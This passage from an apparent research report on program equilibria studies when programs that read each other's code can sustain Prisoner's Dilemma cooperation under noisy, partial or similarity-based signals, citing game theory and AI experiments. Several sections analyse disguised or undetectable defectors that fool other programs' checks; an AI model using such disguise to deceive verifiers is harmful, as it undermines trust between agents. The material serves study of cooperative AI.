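A common objection is that a rational person would acquire the disposition, let others see it, and then ignore it. After Anna and Ben have recognised each other as constrained maximizers, she would still gain 1 by defecting. Gauthier replied that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when the act leaves the person worse off. Someone who plans to defect at the last moment does not have the disposition, and others have some chance of noticing. The strength of this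 reply depends on how well they can notice. If people could drop the disposition without any outward sign, e would rise to equal s, and the condition would fail for every r.

This temptation does not arise with programs, because a player cannot intervene after submitting one. Bachi and colleagues make a similar assumption about people, who in their model cannot change their strategies after talking. They note that Ken Binmore criticised Gauthier for lacking microeconomic foundations, and they offer their model as a formal version of Gauthier's idea. They answer Binmore by making the choice of disposition a move in a game, but their assumption leaves the objection about the moment of action unanswered.

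In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank suggested that emotions such as love, anger and guilt might hold people to their dispositions. He argued that these emotions make people act against their immediate interests and show in ways that are hard to fake. People who blush when they lie are easier to trust, so blushing can benefit them.

In Frank's model, checking a potential partner takes effort. Suppose that in the running game checking lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and reliably leads a cooperator to another cooperator. A cooperator who checks then gets 2.5, and one who takes the first partner available gets, on average, 3 times the share of cooperators. Checking is worthwhile only if fewer than five in six people are cooperators. Above that share people stop checking and defectors prosper, so the population settles at a mixture of the two types.

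Frank also had evidence that people can read each other. Bachi and colleagues report that subjects predicted their partners' choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma quite accurately after talking for 30 minutes, and less accurately after only ten. About 84% chose the action they expected from their partner. These results do not show how well a determined deceiver would have done, so they give little indication of e.

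### Rules that spread by imitation

Gauthier takes the share of constrained maximizers as given. In Levine and Pesendorfer's model, the share changes as players imitate one another, and this sets a stricter limit on noise than equilibrium alone requires.

Let P be the probability that a player receives a particular signal when the opponent follows the same rule, and Q its probability when the rules differ. Each action costs the player c and gives the opponent b. Levine and Pesendorfer proved that the rule that prevails in the long run responds to each signal with the action that maximises

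(P − Q)b − (P + Q)c.

In the running game, cooperating adds 3 to the opponent's payoff and subtracts 1 from the cooperator's, while defecting changes neither. The prevailing rule therefore cooperates when 3(P − Q) > P + Q, which simplifies to P > 2Q, the factor of two mentioned earlier.

Suppose the signal is either "same" or "different" and is correct equally often in both cases. Cooperating on "same" is an equilibrium if the signal is correct at least 60% of the time. This rule prevails in the long run only if the signal is correct more than two-thirds of the time. Below that level the population ends up defecting, and just above it each player cooperates about 67% of the time.

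The stricter limit comes from the way one rule replaces another. One player tries the new rule, others copy it by chance until it earns more than the old one, and then deliberate imitation completes the change. If a rule earns more than a rival whenever at least half of the population uses it, displacing it takes more chance copying than displacing the rival. When chance copying is rare, even a small difference in the amount needed keeps the population using the rule that is harder to displace almost all the time. The stricter limit therefore requires a rule to earn more than its rival when half of the population uses it. Setting r = 1/2 in Gauthier's condition gives the same requirement, s > 2e.

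Blank readings matter more here than they do for Bachi and colleagues. A blank is equally likely whether the rules are the same or different, so P = Q and the formula gives −2Pc. The best response to a blank is therefore the action with the lowest cost, which is defection. So nice_0 prevails, even when readings succeed often enough for two copies of nice_1 to be in equilibrium. At p = 0.9, nice_1 would give everyone 3, but a population that starts with it eventually moves to nice_0 and averages 2.80. When the population is split evenly between the two rules, nice_0 earns more because it defects on blanks while nice_1 cooperates.

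Misreading can also leave players worse off than if they had no signals at all. Levine and Pesendorfer give an example with a hostile action, which harms both the opponent and the player who takes it. Suppose we add such an action to the running game, and it takes 3 from the opponent and leaves the player 0.5 worse off than defecting. If the signal is correct 60% of the time, it is too weak to support cooperation but strong enough to support hostility. The prevailing rule is to defect on "same" and attack on "different". Since everyone uses that rule, each player wrongly attacks 40% of his opponents, and the average payoff is −0.4. Without signals, everyone would defect and get 1.

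These results assume that every rule reads its opponents equally well. Levine and Pesendorfer also allow rules to differ in this ability, and show that a rule can prevail if it is at least as good as any rival at telling the two of them apart. A perfect impostor meets this condition without learning anything about its opponent, because its rivals cannot tell the two apart either. It does best by always choosing the action that reduces its own payoff least, so cooperation disappears once such a rule is available.

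### Codes of conduct

Block and Levine extended the model to players in different roles and to more than two players. A code of conduct specifies what everyone should do, so players in different positions can follow the same code even though they act differently. Each player receives a signal that depends on the codes all the players have chosen.

With the running game's payoffs, their two-player condition on the false-alarm rate m and the detection rate d becomes

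d ≥ 1/3 + 2m/3.

Without false alarms, the signal must expose a deviator at least one-third of the time, the same threshold Bachi and colleagues found for full cooperation. The requirement rises to 40% when the false-alarm rate is 10%, and to 67% when the false-alarm rate is 50%.

Block and Levine suggest that such noise could arise if a program cannot compare two texts in full and instead compares randomly chosen lines. Suppose CliqueBot were 100 lines long and Ben changed only the line that makes it cooperate. A program that checked 34 random lines would catch him 34% of the time, which is just enough to deter him. If he had to change five lines, checking eight would be enough. A copy would never cause a false alarm, so two such programs would always cooperate with each other. The lines must be chosen at random, because otherwise Ben could change a line that the program never checks.

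Their general theorem for a single round concerns outcomes that are nearly in equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. For each player, there has to be another player whose chance of receiving a warning rises by at least D if the first one deviates. The player who receives the warning must also be able to impose a loss of at least L on the deviator. Block and Levine proved that a code of conduct can then achieve almost the same payoffs in a strict equilibrium, where anyone who switches does worse, if

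(D(L − ε₁))² > 4Kε.

Here ε₁ is the most that anyone could gain by deviating from the punishment. The number ε combines the original temptation to deviate with the payoff lost when false alarms trigger punishment, and K depends on the number of players and the range of payoffs.

The inequality comes from choosing how often to act on a warning. If players punish with probability x after a warning, a deviator expects to lose about D(L − ε₁)x. This loss must exceed ε + Kx², where Kx² accounts for several players punishing at once. A suitable x exists if the inequality holds.

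The theorem sets no minimum for D, because even a very weak signal is enough if the temptation is small. Suppose cooperating gives the other player 3 as usual, but defecting earns a player only 0.003. Warnings occur 50% of the time between copies and 51% of the time against a defector. If a program defects after every warning, copies cooperate only half the time. If it defects after one warning in ten, copies cooperate 95% of the time, and a defector still earns slightly less than a cooperator.

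The running game is far outside the theorem's range. A player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, and K is 1,440 for these payoffs, so the right-hand side is at least 5,760. The left-hand side cannot exceed 9, even with perfect detection. The earlier limit, d ≥ 1/3 + 2m/3, is therefore the one that matters in this game.

### Blank readings and false readings

These models give different limits partly because they allow different errors:

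| | Can a reading be blank? | Can a cooperator look like a defector? | Can a defector look like a cooperator? | Requirement in the running game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | p ≥ 1/3 for full cooperation |
| Gauthier | Not treated separately | Yes, and both then defect | Yes | 2s > 3e + e(1 − r)/r |
| Levine and Pesendorfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | P > 2Q for every reading that leads to cooperation |
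| Block and Levine, two-player case | No | Yes | Yes | d ≥ 1/3 + 2m/3 |

Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman later considered deception, though still without false alarms, in the working paper *Communication and deception in 2-player games* (2014). Block and Levine report that the three found that more outcomes can become possible if deception is costly enough.

To see how much the kind of error matters, suppose that a reading succeeds with probability p. In one case a failed reading is blank. In the other it shows "same" or "different" at random, and the program cannot tell that it has failed. If both players use the most cooperative strategy that is in equilibrium, each cooperates this often:

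| Readings that succeed | Failed readings are blank | Failed readings are random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% | 86% |
| 90% | 100% | 98% |

At 20%, the best response to a blank is to toss a fair coin, and a random reading has the same effect. Below 20%, a program would need to cooperate on fewer than half of its failed readings without giving up cooperation on the successful ones, which it can do only if it knows which readings failed. Above 20%, it would benefit from cooperating on more than half, but to do so it also has to cooperate with some of the defectors it has correctly identified.

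Full cooperation is therefore impossible in the second case unless every reading succeeds. To cooperate every time, two copies would have to cooperate on "different" as well as on "same", and then either player could get 4 by switching to DefectBot.

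## What happens when programs see only part of each other?

In the models so far, a program reads the other one correctly, wrongly or not at all. It could also learn something true but incomplete, such as who wrote the other program or how it acts in a few test cases. Cooperation can be an equilibrium even if the programs learn very little, but what they learn has to change when a player switches to defection.

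### Acting on a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model partial information with a transparency map, a rule that turns the program Ben submits into a belief for Anna's program. The belief is a list of programs with a probability for each. If Ben submits p₂ and the map is τ, Anna's program p₁ receives τ(p₂) as input and plays p₁(τ(p₂)). If τ(p₂) always gives p₂ a probability of 100%, this is the standard program game. If τ(p₂) is the same whatever Ben submits, Anna's program gets no information about his, as if every reading were blank.

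Under the misreading rule R, Anna's program perceives a single program, which can vary from game to game, and treats it as Ben's actual program. Under the map τ, her program receives the whole list of possibilities, and the list is always the same for a given program of Ben's.

A program now needs a way to act on a list. The threshold version of DupocBot works like this:

```
for each program in the belief:
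    if there is a short enough proof that it cooperates with this program:
        add its probability to the total
if the total is at least α:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The number α is the caution level. At α = 0 the program always cooperates, and at α = 1 it needs a proof for every program it considers possible.

DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, but its threshold version can. Suppose Anna's program learns only who wrote Ben's program. Of that author's programs, 85% are DupocBots and the rest are DefectBots. With a caution level of 0.8, her program cooperates with every program by this author, so Ben can submit one of the DefectBots and get 4. As with misreading, her program's proofs are valid but about the wrong program.

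A second gap is that the proofs concern what the other program does when it is certain that it faces Anna's program, but in the game Ben's program also has only a belief about which program it faces. Suppose Anna's program has a caution level of 0.7 and Ben's has 0.8, and each belief gives a total of 75% to programs that provably cooperate. Then Anna's program cooperates and Ben's defects, even though Ben's would have cooperated if it had been certain.

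### Changes that the other program cannot detect

An undetectable deviation is a change in what Ben's program does that leaves Anna's program with the same belief. Duclaux and colleagues say that Ben has undetectable deviations if, for any program he starts from, any belief his program might receive and any action he wants, he has another program available that looks the same to Anna's program as the first and takes that action when it receives that belief.

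They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that the players do not choose at random.) The proof is short:

1. Suppose Anna's and Ben's programs are in equilibrium, and that Anna's plays x and Ben's plays y.
2. Suppose Ben would get more from some other action z when Anna's program plays x.
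3. Ben can then submit a program that looks the same to Anna's program but plays z on the belief that his old program received.
4. Anna's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays x. Anna has not changed her program, so Ben's new program receives the same belief as his old one and plays z.
5. Ben gets more than before, which contradicts step 1. So y must be a best response to x.
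6. The same argument shows that x is a best response to y, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium remains possible, as in the standard program game, because the players can submit programs that always take those actions.

In the running game, if even one player has undetectable deviations, both programs must defect in any pure equilibrium. If Ben has them, his program must defect because defection is his best response to either of Anna's actions. Anna's program must then defect too, since she would get 0 by cooperating and could get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot.

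No acceptance set can solve this problem. When programs act on beliefs, the acceptance set is the set of beliefs on which Anna's program cooperates. Ben's cooperative program and his undetectable defector produce the same belief, so the set cannot accept one and reject the other. The defector therefore has f = a, as with a perfect disguise, which rules out cooperation in equilibrium. Making the set wider or narrower, raising the caution level or searching for longer proofs would not help Anna's program tell the two apart.

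Which information a program gets about the other matters more than how much it gets. Suppose Anna's program sees only the first 99 lines of Ben's 100-line program, and the last line can override everything before it. Ben can change that line unseen, so cooperation is impossible in equilibrium. If Anna's program instead learns only whether Ben's is an exact copy of itself, it has less information, but enough to run CliqueBot.

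Tests of behaviour can also miss deviations. If Anna's program sees only how Ben's program acts on certain test inputs, Ben can change how it acts on all other inputs without being detected. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter defection only if a program cannot distinguish the real game from a test. Ben's program could distinguish them in the earlier example with harmless faults.

### Eight programs at different levels of transparency

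The theorem covers the case where players can hide any change. To study cases between this and full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues ran an experiment with threshold versions of the eight programs in their full-transparency table. Each of their payoffs is 1 lower than in the running game, which doesn't change the equilibria.

The beliefs are based on a measure of distance between programs. When Ben submits a program, the belief gives each program at distance d from it a weight of exp(−d/T), and the weights are scaled to add up to 100%. A small T concentrates the belief on the true program, while a very large T makes all eight programs almost equally likely.

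They measured the distance between two programs in two ways. The behavioural distance is the number of the eight programs that the two treat differently. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

The transparency level is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal supplies about 1.44 bits on average.

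For each kind of distance, Duclaux and colleagues raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and computed all equilibria at nine caution levels. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common, a process known as replicator dynamics. Full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these transparency levels:

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
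|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate fully, and at a caution level of 1 they need full transparency. Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a threshold level of transparency and remains one at every higher level. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium throughout, but every simulated population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycled among four programs and about 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation.

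The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and full cooperation appears at 0.48. We can see why by working out what a program believes at 0.48 when its opponent is TitForTatBot, which cooperates with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot:

| Possible opponent | Distance from TitForTatBot | Probability | Does DupocBot cooperate with it? |
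|---|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | 0 | 65.3% | Yes |
| DupocBot | 2 | 10.8% | Yes |
| EBot | 2 | 10.8% | No |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 4.4% | Yes |
| DBot | 3 | 4.4% | No |
| OBot | 4 | 1.8% | No |
| CupodBot | 4 | 1.8% | No |
| DefectBot | 5 | 0.7% | No |

At 0.48, the programs that DupocBot accepts add up to 80.5%, just over its caution level, so it cooperates with TitForTatBot. At 0.47, the total is about 79.9%, so it defects. TitForTatBot cooperates with DupocBot in both cases, because its own total is about 93%. At 0.47, a player facing TitForTatBot can therefore get 4 by switching to DupocBot. At 0.48, this no longer works, and two copies of TitForTatBot are in equilibrium.

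At a transparency of 0.48, two DupocBots still defect against each other, because each assigns only 73% probability to the other being a program it accepts. They begin to cooperate at about 0.58. At full transparency, both players use DupocBot at least one-ninth of the time in every fully cooperative equilibrium. TitForTatBot can sustain cooperation on its own at 0.48 but not at full transparency, where it recognises OBot, cooperates with it and gets 0. At 0.48, it is too uncertain about OBot to cooperate, which protects it from that outcome.

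Cooperation jumps from none to full partly because the model's signals are coarse but not random, so a and f are each either 0 or 1 for any two programs. If the beliefs varied from game to game, cooperation could change more gradually. The thresholds therefore do not show how much misreading cooperation can survive.

These thresholds also depend on the rule the programs use. Whenever transparency is above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so any deviation among them can be detected. A program that compared the whole belief with the one its own copy would produce could act like CliqueBot and cooperate in equilibrium far below these thresholds. The threshold versions cannot do this because they reduce the belief to a single total.

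The library has only eight programs, and adding a ninth would change both the beliefs and the ways to deviate. The results also depend on the convention about proof lengths under which DupocBot rejects DBot and EBot. Under the opposite convention, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency. At high caution levels, it is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, but not between them.

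### Seeing only how similar the other program is

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, reduce what a program learns to one number, a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ. In their simplest model, each player chooses a cutoff. The program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most its cutoff, and otherwise defects. The programs vary only in their cutoffs, θ₁ and θ₂, so the observed difference is

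|θ₁ − θ₂| + noise.

Suppose each program has its own noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If Anna and Ben both choose a cutoff of 1, the true difference is 0, so the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

Now suppose Ben lowers his cutoff by δ, where δ is at most 0.5. The true difference rises to δ, so Anna's program cooperates with probability 1 − δ. Ben's program cooperates with probability 1 − 2δ, because the difference has risen by δ and his cutoff has also fallen by δ. His average payoff is

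3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ.

Ben therefore loses by lowering his cutoff. He also loses by raising it, because that too makes his program less similar to Anna's. With Anna's cutoff at 1, the results are:

| Ben's cutoff | Anna's program cooperates | Ben's program cooperates | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 50% | 1.75 | 2.75 |
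| 0.9 | 90% | 80% | 2.50 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 100% | 3.50 | 1.50 |

A small deviation is hard to detect here, but it also gains little. For a cutoff of 0.9, f = 0.9 and q = 0.8, so 3f − q = 1.9, which is less than 2a = 2. The equilibrium condition holds because the measured difference grows in proportion to the deviation.

### More noise, and other kinds of noise

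Oesterheld and colleagues show that in this model, the amount of noise in the measure doesn't affect whether the players can cooperate. If the noise ranges from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the players can choose cutoffs of 10 and still always cooperate. To defect as often as before, Ben now has to lower his cutoff ten times as far, which also increases the measured difference tenfold. This works because the cutoffs have no upper limit. If the measure had a fixed maximum, the players would not have the same freedom to scale their cutoffs with the noise.

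The shape of the noise does matter. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no finite cutoff makes cooperation certain. Cooperation is certain if both programs cooperate whatever they observe, but such programs are not in equilibrium. With normally distributed noise, each program cooperates about 96% of the time in the running game's most cooperative equilibrium. If cooperation gave the other player 2 instead of 3, that figure would be 50%.

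Disguise does more damage than ordinary noise. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who try to make the observed difference exactly 0, whatever the true difference. Suppose this works with probability s, and both players have a cutoff of 1 with the original noise. If Ben switches to a program that always defects, Anna's program cooperates only when the disguise works, so he averages 3s + 1. Full cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium only if s is at most 2/3, the same limit as for f. Stretching the cutoffs does not help, because a successful disguise removes the observed difference.

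### What a similarity signal can achieve

The main theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues applies to any two-player game. For some measure of difference, an outcome is possible in equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least what he can guarantee himself against an opponent trying to minimise his payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these outcomes include full cooperation and are the same ones that full access to code allows.

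The measure needs only two values, such as 0 if both players submit the programs meant to produce the outcome and 1 if either submits anything else. Each of these programs plays its part in the outcome when it observes 0 and punishes when it observes 1. CliqueBot uses the same idea, but it compares the programs itself instead of relying on a signal. The theorem shows that a suitable signal exists, but it does not guarantee that players will have one.

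The signal also has to depend on the programs themselves. Suppose each player picks a label from 1 to 100 along with his program, and the programs see only each other's labels. Ben can switch to DefectBot without changing his label, so the other program can't detect the switch. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that both players always defect in every equilibrium of this game. In simulated populations, labels have sustained some cooperation, but it never settles under one label, because defectors eventually adopt the label that cooperators use. Cooperation then has to start again under another.

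Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to use a similarity signal. They built a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network can match more or less closely. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. Each network had about 9,000 adjustable parameters and received one number, the average difference between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise.

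The two networks took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other. In all 26 runs that started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting. A network gains nothing from being similar to a random opponent, so it has no incentive to learn to cooperate with similar opponents.

In another 28 runs, Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. The resulting networks cooperated when the difference was small and defected more as it grew. The networks then trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

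The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then partly unlearned it. They had also practised distinguishing copies from random networks, which is easier than distinguishing copies from networks trained to exploit others. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this training can produce networks that cooperate with opponents too different from them. In this report's terms, f could be higher than the experiment suggests.

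*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* looks at how language models respond when they learn how similar they are to the other player. Their responses differ drastically, although some models behave consistently across games and payoffs. When the models judge similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rate it as highly similar to their own. These ratings would do little to expose a defector that reasons in a familiar way. In the paper's model of this behaviour, cooperation is an equilibrium if the similarity score is high enough.

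### A cooperative partner who is different

In the cutoff model, Anna's program treats any difference from its partner as a reason to defect, even if the partner is cooperative. Suppose her cutoff is 1 and Ben's is 1.5. Each program always cooperates with its own copy, and Ben's is more generous. When they meet, Ben's program always cooperates but Anna's cooperates only half the time, so Anna averages 3.5 and Ben 1.5. If Ben's cutoff is 2 or more, Anna's program always defects against him and he gets 0.

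A partner that always cooperates fares worst, because its cutoff is in effect infinite, so it differs from Anna's program as much as possible. The signal measures how far apart the two programs are but not which is more cooperative, so a program more cooperative than Anna's can look exactly like one that is less cooperative.

Still, similarity-based programs handle small differences better than CliqueBot does. With cutoffs of 1 and 0.9, the two programs cooperate 90% and 80% of the time, and both players earn at least 2.5. Two CliqueBots whose texts differ by one character would earn 1 each.

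How much diversity similarity-based cooperation tolerates depends on what the measure counts as a difference. The measure in the experiment compared only the networks' outputs, so networks with completely different internal settings could still have a difference of 0. Such a measure removes CliqueBot's original weakness because it ignores harmless differences like an extra space. But it does not make programs cooperate with partners that reach cooperation by a different policy. Similarity-based cooperation therefore tolerates noise well but diversity only to a limited extent.

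### Could less information be better?

Oesterheld told Filan in 2026 that a player may not even want to see the opponent's full source code, partly because full transparency allows too many equilibria. He has "very mixed feelings" about theorems that show almost any outcome is possible, because many of those outcomes are bad, though game theorists often welcome such theorems. Filan added that having more equilibria makes the players less likely to coordinate on one. Oesterheld suggested that there may be fewer equilibria when players have less information, perhaps in an extreme case only one more than in the original game.

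His example was similarity-based cooperation, and a second theorem in that paper supports him. It applies to symmetric games with additive payoffs, such as the running game. The measure of difference must treat the two players alike, and no two programs can count as more similar than a program and its copy. A player must also be able to play any strategy while making his program look as different as possible. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium, unless another equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The main idea of the proof is that a player who gets less than the other can often do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

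The experiment by Duclaux and colleagues gives some further support. At full transparency, their eight programs have three kinds of equilibrium: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both players cooperate in 61% of games and average 2.5 in the running game's payoffs. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, the mixture appears only once transparency reaches 0.71. Between 0.48 and 0.70, full cooperation and full defection are the only equilibria. Reducing transparency therefore removes the mediocre equilibrium first, and reducing it further removes full cooperation too. The same happens at every caution level from 0.5 to 0.9.

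However, less information does not always mean fewer equilibria. In the cutoff model with noise from 0 to 1, any two programs with the same cutoff between 0 and 1 are in equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. These are easy to rank because both players prefer a cutoff of 1.

A signal with only two values can also support very unequal outcomes. In the equilibrium described earlier, one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. A measure that is 0 only when the players submit the two programs for this outcome would make it an equilibrium again. The second theorem excludes this measure because it treats those two different programs as more similar than a program and its own copy. Bad equilibria disappear because the signal measures similarity sensibly, not just because it carries less information.

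## Can a program allow for errors it knows about?

An author who knows how often readings fail can write a program that allows for the errors. The program could read several times, forgive some bad readings, weigh each reading against what it expects, or accept a partner that provably cooperates often enough. To compare these remedies, suppose that a reading is either "good" (the other program is a copy) or "bad" (it is not), and that it is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the other program is a copy. A program that cooperates only on a good reading has a = 0.90 and f = 0.10, and two copies of it average 2.80 each.

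### Reading more than once

If errors in separate readings are independent, a program can read three times and follow the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong. When each reading has a 10% chance of error, this happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With five readings, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time.

Following the majority is not the best rule in the running game, because the condition 2a ≥ 3f leaves room for a much higher f:

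| The program cooperates if | a | f | Payoff of two copies | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only reading is good | 0.900 | 0.100 | 2.80 | 1.30 |
| All three readings are good | 0.729 | 0.001 | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| At least two of three are good | 0.972 | 0.028 | 2.94 | 1.08 |
| At least one of three is good | 0.999 | 0.271 | 3.00 | 1.81 |

A program that needs only one good reading can read its opponent up to ten times. An eleventh reading raises f to 0.69, which makes DefectBot profitable.

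Repeated reading helps most when simulated programs can misread too. In the earlier example, ε was 0.05 and the program at each level had a 5% chance of misreading its opponent as DefectBot. Two ε-grounded FairBots cooperated only 51% of the time. If every program in the chain follows the majority of three readings, they cooperate 88% of the time. Each program still runs its opponent only once, so the chain doesn't branch.

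Rereading doesn't correct errors that all the readings share. Suppose that in 4% of games a fault damages Ben's text before Anna's program first reads it, and that independent errors bring the total error rate of each reading to 10%. The majority of three readings is then wrong 5.1% of the time, and no number of readings brings this below 4%. A program that always interprets the same text the same way gains nothing by rereading it.

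Reading a program several times and taking the majority verdict can do harm when the program is disguised. The disguised defector in the earlier example passed as cooperative in 70% of readings. If the readings are independent, it passes in at least two of three readings 78% of the time.

Incentives are also a problem. Anna's extra readings make her program cooperate with Ben's more often, which raises his payoff and slightly lowers hers. Suppose both programs follow the majority of three readings, and Ben switches to a version that reads only once. If Anna's program accepts both versions equally often, Ben's average payoff rises from 2.94 to 3.02. Her program therefore has to check how carefully Ben's program reads. CliqueBot does this automatically, but a program that accepts every roughly cooperative partner does not.

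### Forgiving some bad readings

A program can also cooperate with probability g after a bad reading. With 10% errors in both directions,

a = 0.9 + 0.1g
f = 0.1 + 0.9g.

The condition 2a ≥ 3f then holds as long as g is at most 0.6. Above that, a program gets a higher payoff by defecting. When g is 0.6, a is 0.96 and f is 0.64, so two copies average 2.92.

If the error rate is e in both directions, the largest possible g is (2 − 5e)/(3 − 5e), which gives these values:

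| Error rate | Largest g | a without forgiveness | a with forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.900 | 0.960 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With no errors, the limit is 2/3, the same as the limit on ε for the ε-grounded FairBot. The two limits match because that program's ε clause is a form of forgiveness.

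Forgiveness is less efficient than taking another reading because it helps defectors more than cooperators. At a 10% error rate, a defector produces nine times as many bad readings as a copy does. Forgiveness also fails Levine and Pesendorfer's stricter test, P > 2Q, so it would not last in their population.

### Discounting a bad reading

Another approach is to estimate how likely a bad reading is to be true. Suppose Anna thinks that 99% of partners are cooperative. Of 1,000 partners, 990 are cooperative and ten are defectors. 99 of the cooperative partners and nine of the defectors produce a bad reading. A partner with a bad reading is therefore cooperative with probability 99/108, or about 92%.

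A program that cooperates whenever this probability is at least 90% will cooperate after every reading. It has a = 1 and f = 1, so DefectBot gets 4. The program's estimate is correct for the population Anna had in mind, but it doesn't deter defection, so the population won't stay 99% cooperative if other players notice.

Independent readings help here too. Two bad readings lower the probability of a cooperative partner to 55%, and three lower it to 12%. But the more cooperative the population is, the more bad readings the program needs to conclude that its partner is probably uncooperative. In an equilibrium where everyone submits the cooperative program, a bad reading is always an error, and no number of them should change the program's estimate.

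The beliefs in the model by Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem. They don't depend on how common a program is, so a high rate of cooperation cannot cancel out a bad signal.

### Bagwell's argument

Economists know this difficulty from the theory of commitment, where a player gains by moving first and letting the other player see the move. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates this advantage.

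Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give these payoffs for two firms that choose how much to produce, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader produces a normal amount | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does, so both choose normal output and get 1. If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader can produce a lot. The follower's best response is to produce little, and the leader gets 2.

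Now suppose the follower's signal is wrong 10% of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader produces a lot, it will treat a "normal" signal as an error and produce little anyway. But then the leader can get 3 by producing a normal amount. If neither firm randomises, then in the only equilibrium both produce a normal amount, however small the error rate.

Van Damme and Hurkens's reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), showed that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. The example has another equilibrium, in which the leader produces a lot 90% of the time. A "normal" signal is then equally likely to be true or false, because both cases have probability 0.9 × 0.1. The follower is therefore willing to randomise, and produces little after every "a lot" signal and after 37.5% of "normal" signals. The leader averages 1.875 from either choice, close to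 the 2 it would get with perfect observation, and the gap disappears as the error rate approaches zero.

The follower in this equilibrium forgives some bad signals, as in the previous remedy. It takes the rest seriously only because the leader actually deviates 10% of the time. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the result to more players. Except in games with special payoffs, equilibria with small errors come close to at least one outcome that perfect observation allows.

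Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the one with commitment. Oechssler and Schlag examined several ways players might learn, and only one of them always led to commitment. In a finite population where players very rarely try strategies at random, commitment disappears if the number of players is larger than 1 divided by the error rate, which means more than 100 players at a 1% error rate.

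People seem to do better than this. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for small amounts of money. With a 1% error rate, 19 of the 20 leaders committed in the fifth and last round. With a 10% error rate, 9 of 11 leaders committed in each of the last three rounds of a ten-round session. Followers mostly trusted the signals, going against the signal for commitment in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned that committing earned them more.

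### Programs that must follow the reading

A program can be written to respond, as these followers did, to the reading itself instead of a belief about the other player. Bagwell's model concerns players who choose actions, so we can only infer whether his argument still applies to programs.

Fixing a rule in advance is not enough to make the follower always follow the signal. Oechssler and Schlag already let the follower choose a complete rule for responding to signals. If the leader produces a lot, always following the signal gives the follower 0.9, while always producing little gives it 1. The follower will choose to always follow the signal only if its choice of rule affects what the leader does.

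This requires the leader to have some chance of seeing the rule. Suppose that when the follower's program always produces little, the leader notices with probability d and switches to normal output. The follower then averages 1 − d if it ignores its signals, so it has no reason to ignore them if d is at least 10%.

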